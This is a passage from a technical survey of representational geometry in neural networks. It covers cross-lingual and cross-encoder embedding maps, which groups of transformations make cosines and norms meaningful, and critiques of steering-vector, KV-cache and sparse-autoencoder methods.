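The first widely known maps of this kind connected languages. Mikolov, Le and Sutskever (2013), in *Exploiting Similarities among Languages for Machine Translation*, trained word vectors separately on English, Spanish and Czech text. A word vector is a list of numbers learned from the contexts in which a word appears. They took the 5,000 most frequent words of one language, translated them with Google Translate, and fitted a matrix W to minimise the sum of ‖Wx − z‖² over the pairs, where x is a word's vector and z is the vector of its translation. To translate a new word, they computed Wx and chose the word in the other language whose vector had the highest cosine similarity to Wx.

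On the next 1,000 words, the first choice was correct for 33% of words from English to Spanish and 27% from English to Czech, compared with 13% and 5% for matching words by spelling. With word vectors trained on several billion words, English-to-Spanish accuracy rose to 53%, and the correct word was among the first five choices 75% of the time.

Mikolov and colleagues describe the relation as "a rotation and scaling", but they did not constrain the linear map W or test a rotation. Their best English-to-Spanish results used 800-dimensional English vectors and 200-dimensional Spanish ones, so W discarded at least 600 dimensions. Their result is therefore weaker than affine equivalence. They also compared W with neural network classifiers, which did no better, so nonlinear maps seem to offer little advantage here.

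The training objective doesn't require a rotation either. Their models predict words from inner products between input and output vectors. Applying any invertible matrix to the input vectors and its inverse transpose to the output vectors leaves these products unchanged, as with a softmax output layer.

Later work restricted the map to rotations and reflections. Xing, Wang and colleagues (2015), in *Normalized Word Embedding and Orthogonal Transform for Bilingual Word Translation*, combined such a map with vectors of equal length. The two choices fit together because, as with a final RMSNorm, rotations and reflections are the only linear maps that preserve every vector's length. Smith, Turban and colleagues (2017), in *Offline bilingual word vectors, orthogonal transformations and the inverted softmax*, argue that the map between languages should be orthogonal. They raised first-choice accuracy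 for English-to-Italian translation to 43%, compared with 34% for Mikolov's mapping. However, they used a new rule for choosing among candidate translations to get this result, so the gain does not measure the effect of restricting the map.

Smith and colleagues also fitted a rotation without a dictionary, by pairing words spelled identically in both languages, and still reached 40%. Some of these pairs are wrong, such as "camera", which means "room" in Italian. A small group of transformations, such as the rotations, leaves less freedom to fit such errors.

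*Characterizing Departures from Linearity in Word Translation* (2018) questions whether even an unconstrained linear map is adequate. It fitted separate maps to neighbourhoods of related words, such as those around "multivitamins", and found that the maps differed more the further apart the neighbourhoods were. This evidence against linearity is limited because words in one neighbourhood vary in relatively few directions and so barely constrain the map in the others. Two local fits could therefore differ even if one linear map held everywhere.

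### Translating between pretrained encoders

In 2022, Moschella and colleagues proposed a way to compare networks without fitting a map. Their *relative representations* replace each activation with its cosines to the activations of a fixed set of *anchor* inputs. Rotations, reflections and rescaling don't change these cosines, so if two networks differ only by such a transformation, a classifier trained on the cosines from one also works on those from the other. A shift can change the cosines, because they are computed without first centering the activations.

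Maiorca, Moschella and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Space Translation via Semantic Alignment*, instead used the anchors to fit a map between the original activations, so they could keep existing classifiers. They trained a linear classifier on the activations of each pretrained image or text encoder, then gave it mapped activations from a different encoder. They tried affine maps and rotations or reflections with two kinds of preprocessing, either standardising each coordinate to mean 0 and variance 1 or scaling each activation to length 1. The table gives mean accuracy over pairs of encoders.

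| Dataset | Classifier with its own encoder | Affine, standardised | Rotation, standardised | Affine, length 1 | Rotation, length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| CIFAR-100, coarse classes | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| CIFAR-100, fine classes | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| MNIST | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
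| TREC (text) | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| AG News (text) | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| DBpedia (text) | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| IMDB (text) | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.59 |

Without any map, accuracy was close to chance. With standardised coordinates, restricting the map to rotations did not lower accuracy on average, and Maiorca and colleagues conclude that the relation between these encoders is mostly orthogonal.

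But standardising divides each coordinate by its own standard deviation, and the map back multiplies each coordinate by a different standard deviation. Because of these factors, as with separate RMSNorm gains, the full map is generally not a similarity transformation. Scaling each whole activation to length 1 doesn't stretch any coordinate relative to another, so the last two columns are a better test of rotations. The restriction lowered scores in those columns by 2.4 percentage points on average and by 6 on DBpedia.

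The true loss may be larger, because the affine maps were hard to fit. The number of anchors was close to the width of the activations, which is where least squares does worst on new inputs. Maiorca and colleagues fitted the affine maps by gradient descent, and also fitted linear maps, which have no shift, by least squares. With standardised anchors, the best shift is zero, so the two fits should agree. The affine maps nevertheless did better on all nine datasets, for example 0.68 against 0.62 on the fine classes of CIFAR-100. The fitting method alone can therefore make as much difference as the choice of group.

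They also turned each least-squares matrix into a rotation or reflection by setting its singular values to 1, and argued that the small drops in accuracy showed the matrices were already almost orthogonal. Accuracy rose slightly on CIFAR-10 but fell from 0.74 to 0.57 on TREC.

Relative representations did worse than fitted rotations, scoring 0.80 on CIFAR-10 and 0.30 on the fine classes of CIFAR-100. Both methods assume that angles match, so the choice of group is unlikely to explain the gap. A more likely reason is that fitting a rotation averages out mismatches over all anchors, whereas each relative coordinate depends on a single anchor.

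Autoencoders gave a different result. Maiorca and colleagues trained pairs of image autoencoders that differed only in their random seeds, and used 1,000 anchors to fit maps between their 500-dimensional activations. On MNIST, the mapped activations had a mean cosine of 0.94 with the true ones for affine maps and 0.90 for rotations. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 0.96 and 0.93. They conclude that a larger group of transformations than rotations relates these representations. Using rotations instead of affine maps had little effect on the reconstructed images. The reconstruction error was 0.02 for both maps on MNIST and rose from 0.05 to 0.06 on CIFAR-100.

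The map between two networks with the same architecture thus clearly departed from a rotation, while encoders with different architectures seemed to need little more than one. But the tests differed, because the autoencoder experiment measured the activations directly, whereas the classifiers could ignore most directions in activation space.

*Unsupervised Latent Space Alignment with Hyperspherical Geodesic Matching* (2026) fitted rotations or reflections without using information about which activations came from the same input. For pairs of identical models trained separately, 1,024 unpaired samples gave stitching accuracies similar to those from 1,024 known pairs. This is possible only if the two clouds of activations have similar and sufficiently irregular shapes, since rotating a round Gaussian cloud doesn't change it. The study considered only orthogonal maps, so it did not measure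 what an affine map would add.

### Image–text models

Models such as CLIP have an image encoder and a text encoder, trained so that the embeddings of an image and its caption have a high inner product. In *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning*, Gupta, Kansal and colleagues asked whether a single rotation or reflection Q can match both encoders of one model to those of another. They compared OpenAI's CLIP with a version trained on the LAION-400M dataset, and with two other image–text models, SigLIP and FLAVA.

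They fitted Q to centred image activations only. On photographs of pets, this raised the mean cosine between the two models' activations for the same image from near 0 to about 0.8–0.9. The same Q also greatly improved the match between text activations. A Q fitted on the pet photographs also worked on Caltech-101, a dataset of varied objects.

The full map is a different isometry for images than for texts. Gupta and colleagues subtract the source model's mean before applying Q, then add the target model's mean. They keep Q fixed but use separate means for images and texts, and recompute those means for each new dataset.

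Adding the target mean also makes the cosines harder to interpret. If the mean accounts for 60% of the squared length of a typical activation, a map that sends every image to the mean has a cosine of about 0.77 with the correct activations, so a cosine of 0.8 would be only slightly better. Gupta and colleagues find that centring raises cosines substantially but has little effect on whether a mapped activation's nearest neighbour has the right class. The class results are therefore better evidence of a match.

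One of their measures maps both the images and the texts with Q, then classifies the images by their inner products with the texts. Every rotation preserves these inner products, so without centring a random rotation would score as well as the best one. A good score on this measure is therefore not evidence that Q matches the two models. Q also did well on the informative measures, which compare mapped activations with the target model's own.

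Gupta and colleagues also compared Q with an unconstrained linear map and a small neural network. Both gave higher cosines between images than the rotation did, so the relation between the image encoders is not exactly a rotation. But the rotation was better at classifying images with mapped texts. (The paper's main text and appendix disagree about which map gives the higher cosine between texts.)

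This comparison is unfair to the linear map. The paper proves that if two models of equal width have the same inner products between images and texts, and an invertible matrix A relates their image embeddings, then A⁻ᵀ relates their text embeddings. Text embeddings therefore change with the coordinates in the same way readout directions do. Gupta and colleagues applied A to the texts, which is correct only if A is a rotation or reflection. The rotation's advantage shows that it is a convenient single map for both encoders, but not that a general linear map fails. A fairer test would apply A to the images and A⁻ᵀ to the texts.

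Two OpenAI CLIP models with different architectures, probably trained on the same data, matched more closely than models trained on different data. Gupta and colleagues also used a rectangular matrix Q to map a 512-dimensional CLIP model into a 768-dimensional one, and classification remained accurate.

### Large language models

Matching language models is harder because their tokenizers split text differently, so the rows of X and Y may not correspond. In *Towards Measuring Representational Similarity of Large Language Models*, Klabunde, Ben Amor and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem by using only the last token of each prompt. They compared the final layers of 11 models with about 7 billion parameters on common-sense questions and on programming problems. All their measures were invariant to rotations, reflections and changes of scale.

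Some models were more similar than others, and which ones stood out depended on the measure. Falcon, for example, was unusual on the common-sense questions by two of the four measures but not the other two. The rank correlation between the measures' results averaged 0.35 on those questions and 0.65 on the programming problems. Choosing a group therefore doesn't settle how similar two models are, because measures that ignore the same transformations can give very different weights to the differences that remain.

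Klabunde and colleagues did not fit affine maps or test on new inputs, so we can't tell from their results how much accuracy would be lost by using a rotation instead of an affine map. An affine comparison on the programming problems would also have been meaningless, because HumanEval has 164 problems and models of this size typically have about 4,096 coordinates, so an affine map would almost certainly have fitted perfectly.

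### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, predicts that convergence increases with model size, even across different kinds of data. It is an equivalence claim, but Yao and colleagues point out that it leaves the group open, and that its truth depends on which group we choose:

- Under affine maps, it is nearly trivial on few inputs.
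- Under isometries, it is implausible, because models with different widths, tokenizers and training objectives have no reason to agree on absolute distances.
- Under similarity transformations, it is a substantive claim that could be true or false.

In practice, researchers test whether two models' representations match by comparing their nearest neighbours and Gram matrices. Yao and colleagues place these tests close to the similarity group. They add that a match also depends on the inputs, since two models can have matching neighbourhoods on one set but not on another.

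Gupta and colleagues report that inner products between images and texts agree well across CLIP models, but that inner products between two images do not. A rotation about the origin would preserve both, so the mismatch in the image-to-image products must come from shifts, which centring removes, or from real differences in shape.

Evidence that models converge as they grow also needs a comparison with chance. On 1,000 inputs, spreading the variance of two unrelated models over 200 directions instead of 50 raises their average CKA from about 0.05 to about 0.20. CKA could therefore rise with model size even if larger models had no more in common. The shuffling method in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* corrects for this. Agreement on the ten nearest neighbours is less affected, because its chance level on 1,000 inputs is about 1% at any width.

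### Do individual neurons match?

Reordering neurons is an isometry, but most isometries mix neurons together. If two networks match under reordering alone, they share individual neurons as well as the overall shape of their activations. Measures that ignore rotations cannot detect whether individual neurons match.

Suppose one network has two uncorrelated units with equal variance, one for topic and one for tense, and a second network has the same units in the opposite order. After reordering, matched units have a correlation of 1. If we rotate the second network's activations by 45 degrees, each of its units becomes an equal mixture of topic and tense. The best average correlation between matched units then falls to 0.71, but CCA, CKA and the Procrustes distance don't change.

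Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, used this effect to test whether networks share their axes. The simplest method pairs each neuron in one network with its most similar neuron in the other, but this favours wide networks. Two networks with nothing in common can both match a third perfectly if the third contains copies of all their neurons. Khosla and Williams instead give every neuron in a network the same total weight, which can be split among several partners. The wide network in the example then has a similarity of only 0.5 to each of the others. If the networks have the same width, the method reduces to one-to-one matching.

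In one experiment, researchers took two trained image classifiers and gradually rotated one network's activations from the original axes towards random ones. The average correlation between matched neurons fell steadily. If the original axes were arbitrary, the rotation would have made no systematic difference. The correlation fell in early and late convolutional layers, and for networks that differed in random seed, architecture (ResNet20 and VGG16) or training data (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100).

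The axes of these networks are therefore more alike than expected by chance, though their neurons aren't identical. This is compatible with the low share of universal neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found in GPT-2, because weak similarity across many neurons can raise the average correlation without producing many close matches.

Khosla and Williams suggest that nonlinearities such as ReLU are responsible, because they act on each coordinate separately. This fits the symmetries of ReLU layers, which exclude general rotations. The result does not necessarily hold for a transformer's residual stream, where the function doesn't depend on the choice of axes, although the optimiser may still favour some axes over others.

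They also compared four image networks with brain scans of people looking at 1,000 images. Linear regression gave similar results for all the networks and brain regions. Soft matching distinguished the networks, and showed a closer match for convolutional networks than for transformers in the ventral visual stream, a pathway associated with recognising objects. Using a smaller group of transformations made the comparison more sensitive, but this doesn't show that the smaller group is the right one. Each measurement in these scans averages over many thousands of nerve cells, so matching it with a single artificial neuron doesn't compare individual cells.

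### Maps that preserve only topology

Continuous maps with a continuous inverse are at the other end of the scale, and can bend space as well as stretch it. They don't generally preserve straight lines or midpoints, but they do preserve topology, such as whether a set of activations is connected or forms a closed loop. For example, some language models represent the days of the week in a circle. Such a map can distort the circle into any closed loop that doesn't cross itself, but it can't turn the circle into a line segment.

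In two or more dimensions, equivalence under these maps is uninformative on any finite sample, however large, because we can move any n distinct points to any n other distinct positions. We do this by dragging the points one at a time along paths that avoid the rest, bending the surrounding space as we go. Affine equivalence, by contrast, becomes informative once there are more than d + 1 inputs.

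A topological comparison therefore requires estimating the shape of the whole representation from the sample. This is usually done by deciding which activations are close enough to count as connected, so the comparison still depends on distances. In 2024, Lin and Kriegeskorte proposed a version of representational similarity analysis that emphasises topology and gives less weight to exact distances.

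## When is a cosine or a length in activation space a fact about the model?

Interpretability papers often report cosines, norms and dimensions for a single trained network. Such a number can describe the network's function only if it stays the same under every change that preserves the function at the point where the activations are read. Checking this requires knowing which group of transformations preserves the quantity and which changes the architecture allows at that point.

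Yao and colleagues answer the first question with an audit of common quantities, from which this table takes a selection:

| Quantity | Largest group that preserves it | Structure that limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact rank of centred activations | affine maps | linear dependence only |
| Span, and whether one subspace contains another | affine maps | linear dependence only |
| Leading principal subspace | similarity transformations | ordering of directions by variance |
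| Participation ratio | similarity transformations | ratios of variances |
| Cosine between two directions | similarity transformations | an inner product, up to scale |
| Norm of an activation, distance between two | isometries | a fixed unit of length |
| Steering strength (length of an added displacement) | isometries | a fixed unit of length |
| Reconstruction loss | isometries | length of the error vector |

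All three groups include shifts, so similarities and isometries preserve cosines between displacements but not between raw activations, and only isometries without a shift preserve the norms of raw activations. An affine map moves the span along with the activations, but preserves its dimension and its relations to other subspaces.

Whether a quantity passes the test depends on where in the model it is measured. In the residual stream of a pre-norm transformer with RMSNorm, cosines and participation ratios pass, but absolute norms fail. For key vectors and ReLU units, cosines fail too.

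### Cosines between learned embeddings

Recommender systems provide the simplest case of a cosine that the model's predictions do not determine. Let X be a table with a row for each user and a column for each item, recording what each user has consumed. A matrix factorisation model approximates X by XABᵀ. The rows of XA are user embeddings, the rows of B are item embeddings, and the inner product of a user's embedding and an item's embedding is the predicted score. Practitioners often measure the similarity of two items by the cosine between their embeddings.

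Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, compare two training objectives that differ only in the penalty:

1. ‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ‖ABᵀ‖²
2. ‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ(‖XA‖² + ‖B‖²)

The first objective depends on A and B only through their product. For any invertible diagonal matrix D, replacing A by AD and B by BD⁻¹ leaves that product unchanged, so the new pair is an equally good solution. Rotations and reflections also leave it unchanged. Every invertible matrix is a rotation or reflection, followed by a rescaling, followed by another rotation or reflection, so the objective determines A and B only up to an invertible matrix.

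An example with two users and two items shows the effect. The users start at (3, 1) and (3, −1), and the items at (1, 1) and (1, −1). The first user's scores are 4 and 2, and the second user's are 2 and 4. All four rows of the next table give exactly these scores.

| Users | Items | Cosine between the items | Penalty in the second objective, divided by λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, ±1) | (1, ±1) | 0 | 24 |
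| (1.5, ±2) | (2, ±0.5) | 0.88 | 21 |
| (6, ±0.5) | (0.5, ±2) | −0.88 | 81 |
| (1.73, ±1) | (1.73, ±1) | 0.5 | 16 |

Under the first objective, the cosine between the items could be any number between −1 and 1. The second objective selects the last row, which has the smallest penalty these scores allow. The solution to this objective is unique up to rotation, so the cosines are fixed. Braun and colleagues used a penalty of the same form to fix the hidden layer of a linear network.

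Steck and colleagues also show that, in the extreme case where the embeddings have as many coordinates as there are items, some choice of D makes the cosine between any two different items exactly zero. They also simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five clusters, and trained embeddings with 50 coordinates. Three rescalings of the same solution to the first objective gave visibly different maps of item similarity. They compared the maps by eye and reported no score for how well each one recovers the clusters.

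The second objective makes the cosine unique, but Steck and colleagues leave open whether the resulting scaling matches similarity of meaning. They also cite experiments in which the first objective predicted held-out data better, so switching objectives may make predictions worse. One of their remedies is to compute cosines from the predicted scores XABᵀ instead of the embeddings. In the example, the two items have score columns (4, 2) and (2, 4), whose cosine is 0.8 in every row of the table.

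*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) replies that the training objective is at fault. It argues that if training forces every item embedding to have length 1, no rescaling is possible, because rescaling would change some of the lengths. Dividing by the length after training doesn't help, because the arbitrary rescaling has already changed the directions.

The second point is right, but the proof of the first has a gap because stretching one axis can make up for shrinking another. The argument therefore needs enough varied items, as it does with a final RMSNorm. Ruling out everything except rotations and reflections again takes at least k(k+1)/2 items for k coordinates. For k = 50 that is 1,275, so even unit-length embeddings would not have determined the cosines between the 1,000 items in the simulation.

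### Are independent concepts perpendicular?

The same freedom exists at the output of a language model. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) represent a concept such as English-to-French by the average difference between the output vectors of paired words. They point out that the model's probabilities, and therefore the training loss, leave an invertible matrix undetermined, so the Euclidean angle between two concept directions has no special status.

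The LLaMA-2 model that Park and colleagues study is a partial exception, because its final RMSNorm lets the output distribution determine those angles once the gains are removed. But even when the function a model computes determines an angle, the angle can provide little information about meaning.

Park and colleagues choose an inner product by adding an assumption about meaning. They call two concepts *causally separable* if each can vary without the other. English-to-French and male-to-female are separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations, but English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not. A *causal inner product* makes the directions of separable concepts perpendicular.

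Many inner products could satisfy this definition. An inner product on d dimensions has d(d+1)/2 free parameters, and making d mutually separable concepts perpendicular fixes only d(d−1)/2 of them. Park and colleagues say they have no principle for choosing the other d. In practice they use

⟨g₁, g₂⟩ = g₁ᵀC⁻¹g₂,

where g₁ and g₂ are concept directions and C is the covariance matrix of the output vectors, with every token in the vocabulary counted once. This amounts to whitening the output vectors before taking the inner product.

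Each concept direction g gives a displacement C⁻¹g for the final activations, and the inner product of that displacement with a token's output vector is the token's score on the concept. Because C is the covariance of the output vectors, the covariance between the scores for two concepts across the vocabulary is g₁ᵀC⁻¹CC⁻¹g₂ = g₁ᵀC⁻¹g₂. Two concepts are therefore perpendicular exactly when their scores are uncorrelated. This matches the assumption behind the choice of formula, that knowing whether a randomly drawn word is French reveals little about whether it refers to a man or a woman.

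Every affine change of the output vectors preserves this inner product, because C changes along with them. The inner product also turns readout directions into displacements consistently, as the rule Σw does for probes. The drawback is that the geometry depends on the vocabulary, including rare tokens and word fragments.

Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. Under the causal inner product, most pairs of concept directions were nearly perpendicular, though inner products were larger among the verb concepts and among the language pairs. The Euclidean inner product also worked surprisingly well, although the direction from frequent to infrequent words overlapped with many unrelated concepts. In Gemma-2B, only the causal inner product reflected meaning.

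Golechha and colleagues object in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (2025) that whitening in high dimensions would make almost any directions nearly perpendicular. They mainly criticize the follow-up by Park, Choe and colleagues, *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (2025), which uses the same kind of whitening. If a model had at least as many dimensions as tokens, whitening could make all token vectors exactly perpendicular, and any invented system of categories would then show the predicted right angles. Real vocabularies are too large for this, but two random directions in a high-dimensional space are still usually nearly perpendicular. In d dimensions, their cosine has mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√d, which is about 0.016 for LLaMA-2's width of 4,096.

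Their experiments repeated the follow-up's analysis where it should have failed:

- Words for joy came out nearly perpendicular to the direction for sadness, although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions.
- Categories of random words, such as "toaster", "penguin" and "submarine", gave much the same picture as categories of animals.
- So did output vectors from a random, untrained matrix.

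One reader of the post questioned these plots because the direction for a category is computed from the same words that the plot displays, so the words would lie on the expected side whatever the category. This weakens the original plots as much as the random ones.

Park and colleagues don't seem to have replied directly. The best answer in their data is that some concepts are clearly not perpendicular, which chance in high dimensions doesn't explain. But shared words explain part of it. Even if all token vectors were perpendicular and equally long, the differences "accepts" − "accept" and "accepted" − "accept" would have a cosine of 0.5, because both subtract "accept". The verb concepts draw on overlapping lists of verbs, so random vectors would produce some of the same block of high values.

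Park and colleagues also added the displacement C⁻¹g to the model's final activations. After "Long live the", the male-to-female displacement made "queen" more likely than "king" and left the choice between "king" and "King" almost unchanged. At the last layer, the change in the log-ratio of two words' probabilities is exactly the causal inner product of g with the difference between their output vectors. The experiment is therefore less independent than it looks, because it measures the same kind of inner product again.

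The criticism makes a near-zero causal inner product weak evidence by itself, though it doesn't show that the causal inner product is wrong. A more informative test would be to reassign the output vectors to words at random, recompute all the inner products, and check whether the original ones follow meaning more closely than the shuffled ones. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) adopts the construction and notes that the change of coordinates preserves the output distribution. The output distribution therefore can't confirm that these are the right coordinates.

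### Probes and steering vectors

Many papers find a direction for a property such as truthfulness or positive sentiment and add it to the activations to steer the model. The direction may be a difference of means, which is a displacement, or the weights of a probe, which are a readout. Yao and colleagues cite work by Bhalla and colleagues that compares the two kinds of direction by cosine and adds both to activations.

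Similarities preserve the cosine between a probe's weights and a displacement, but a general affine map does not, because it turns the two vectors differently. Only isometries also preserve the effect of adding the weights to an activation. If all activations double in size, the weights of an equivalent probe halve, so a push that was 10% of a typical activation's length becomes 2.5%.

*Inference-time intervention*, which Li, Patel and colleagues published in 2023 to make language models answer more truthfully, repairs part of this problem. The method trains a linear probe on each attention head to separate true from false statements, and selects the heads where the probes work best. While the model generates text, it adds to each selected head's output the displacement

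ασŵ,

where ŵ is the probe's weight vector scaled to length 1, σ is the standard deviation of the activations along ŵ, and α sets the strength. Yao and colleagues point out that if activations change by A = sQ, then ŵ becomes Qŵ and σ becomes sσ. The displacement becomes sQ(ασŵ), exactly as it should, so similarity transformations are now harmless.

If a probe transforms as a readout direction should, adding ασŵ raises its score by ασ‖w‖, which is α standard deviations of the score. Affine maps don't change the scores, so this increase is the same under any affine map, although the direction of the push remains arbitrary.

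Suppose a head has two uncorrelated units with variance 1, and the truth probe is w = (1, 1). With α = 1, the method adds (0.71, 0.71). If we multiply the first unit by 10 and divide the weights that read it by 10 to compensate, the probe becomes (0.1, 1) and the method adds about (0.14, 1.40), which is (0.014, 1.40) in the old coordinates. Both additions raise the truth score by 1.41, but the one computed in the original coordinates changes both units equally, while the one computed after rescaling changes almost only the second unit, so later layers may respond quite differently.

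The architecture allows this change, as it does for value vectors, so two copies of a model that behave identically could behave differently after the same intervention procedure.

The rule Σw, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the head's outputs, removes the ambiguity. The displacement αΣw/σ_w, where σ_w is the standard deviation of the score w · h, also raises the score by α standard deviations. In the example, it is (0.71, 0.71) before the change of coordinates and (7.1, 0.71) after it, and both describe the same push. This consistency doesn't establish that the push makes answers more truthful, which has to be tested by experiment.

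Li, Patel and colleagues also tried the difference between the mean activations for true and false statements. This difference is already a displacement, so its direction needs no correction. But computing the standard deviation σ along a displacement requires an inner product, so scaling by σ introduces the same dependence that it removed for the probe. Adding a fixed multiple of the unscaled difference would be consistent under all affine maps.

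### Steering strength and other absolute lengths

Papers often describe steering strength by a coefficient, but the same coefficient can produce displacements of different lengths. Yao and colleagues contrast two methods that add differences of activations. Contrastive Activation Addition scales the vectors for different behaviours to a common length, and Activation Addition does not. Suppose the average activations for positive and negative film reviews differ by a vector of length 6. With a coefficient of 2, a method that leaves the vector unscaled adds a displacement of length 12, while a method that first scales it to length 1 adds a displacement of length 2.

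In a pre-norm transformer with RMSNorm, the whole residual stream can be rescaled without changing the output, so a vector's length is not a fact about the function the model computes. The claim that "a sentiment vector of length 5 is enough to turn a review positive" therefore describes one setting of the weights. The claim that a vector one tenth as long as the activation is enough still holds after the rescaling.

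Relative lengths also matter when comparing layers. Contrastive Activation Addition doesn't adjust for the growth of the residual stream from layer to layer. If typical activations have length 50 at an early layer and 200 at a late one, an added vector of length 5 is 10% of the first and 2.5% of the second. A weaker effect at the late layer could then be due entirely to the vector's smaller relative length. Reporting the added vector's length as a fraction of the typical activation length at the same layer allows a fair comparison between layers and between models.

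### Cosines between cached keys

When a language model generates text, it stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in a cache that grows with the text. KeyDiff, a method from 2025, saves memory by dropping tokens whose keys have high cosines with other keys in the same head. Yao and colleagues don't dispute that it performs well, but they object to explaining its success by the geometry of the keys, because changes that preserve the model's function can alter that geometry.

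Suppose an attention head has four keys, each with two coordinates, and no rotary encoding. If we divide the first coordinate of every key by 9 and multiply the first coordinate of every query by 9, all attention scores stay the same.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Keys 1 and 2 | (9, 1) and (9, −1) | (1, 1) and (1, −1) |
| Keys 3 and 4 | (3, 3) and (−3, 3) | (0.33, 3) and (−0.33, 3) |
| Cosine between keys 1 and 2 | 0.98 | 0 |
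| Cosine between keys 3 and 4 | 0 | 0.98 |
| Key with the highest average cosine to the others | key 3 | key 1 |

A rule that drops the key with the highest average cosine would remove a different token in each model, although the two models compute the same function until a token is removed. Rotary encoding does not prevent this, because each pair of coordinates can still have its own scale. The KeyDiff paper also reports the norms of the keys and the principal components of the cache, which depend on the same choice of coordinates.

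Yao and colleagues derive a replacement from what a key does. A key affects attention only through its inner products with queries, so two keys are interchangeable if every query gives them nearly the same score. Let Ω be the average of qqᵀ over the queries q that occur. The squared distance

d(k₁, k₂)² = (k₁ − k₂)ᵀΩ(k₁ − k₂)

is the mean squared change in score when one key replaces the other. If queries change by Λ and keys by Λ⁻ᵀ, then Ω becomes ΛΩΛᵀ and the matrices cancel. A shift of all the keys cancels in the difference.

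Suppose the queries have Ω = I before the change. Under the new measure, the squared distance is 4 between keys 1 and 2, and 36 between keys 3 and 4. After the change, the first diagonal entry of Ω is 81 and the second is still 1. The squared distances are still 4 and 36, so keys 1 and 2 are the more redundant pair in both versions. When Ω is a multiple of the identity, the new measure ranks pairs by ordinary distance, and if the keys also have equal norms, cosine gives the same ranking.

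The replacement is derived mathematically, and Yao and colleagues report no test of it as a rule for dropping tokens. It also covers only part of the problem, because dropping a token removes its value vector as well as its key, and two tokens with identical keys can have different values.

Some comparisons between heads avoid depending on each head's internal coordinates by working in the residual stream. Yamagiwa and colleagues, whom Yao and colleagues cite as a good example, compare the subspaces of the stream that different heads read. An invertible change of coordinates inside a head does not change the subspace it reads. Measuring angles between these subspaces still requires an inner product, but the residual stream of a pre-norm transformer with RMSNorm has one that is fixed up to scale.

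### Sparse autoencoders

A *sparse autoencoder* is designed to break activations into interpretable features. An encoder turns an activation h into a long list of codes x, most of them zero, and a decoder reconstructs the activation as ĥ = Dx + b. Each column of D is a direction in activation space, and each code measures how strongly that direction is present. Training minimises the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖² plus a penalty on the codes, such as the sum of their absolute values.

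Yao and colleagues show that the two terms restrict different spaces. Suppose the activations change by an affine map with matrix A. Multiplying D by A, and adjusting the encoder and biases to match, leaves every code unchanged. But the error h − ĥ becomes A(h − ĥ), and A preserves the length of every possible error only if it is a rotation or reflection. The reconstruction loss therefore restricts transformations of activation space to isometries.

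Any invertible matrix B can mix the entries of the codes x without changing the reconstruction, if x becomes B⁻¹x and the dictionary D becomes DB. The L1 sparsity penalty prevents most of this mixing. For example, the codes (1, 0) and (0, 1) each have a penalty of 1, and rotating them by 45 degrees raises it to 1.41. Only reordering the entries of each code and flipping their signs leaves the penalty unchanged for all codes. If the encoder ends in a ReLU, the entries can't be negative, which rules out sign flips as well.

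A change in the scale of the activations is easy to correct for. Doubling the activations multiplies the squared error by 4, and multiplying the sparsity penalty by 4 restores the balance between the two terms. Dividing the error by the total variance also makes the reported error independent of scale.

Unequal stretching can change which features the autoencoder learns, just as it can change which components SVCCA keeps, because leaving out a low-variance feature adds little reconstruction error. The architecture allows value vectors and ReLU units to be stretched unequally without changing the model's output, so which features the autoencoder learns there depends partly on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. The residual stream of a pre-norm transformer with RMSNorm does not allow such stretching.

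A decoder column transforms as a displacement, while an encoder row, which computes a code from the activation, transforms as a readout direction. A cosine between two decoder columns, or between an encoder row and a decoder column, requires similarity geometry. The plain inner product of an encoder row with a decoder column does not, because it pairs a readout direction with a displacement.
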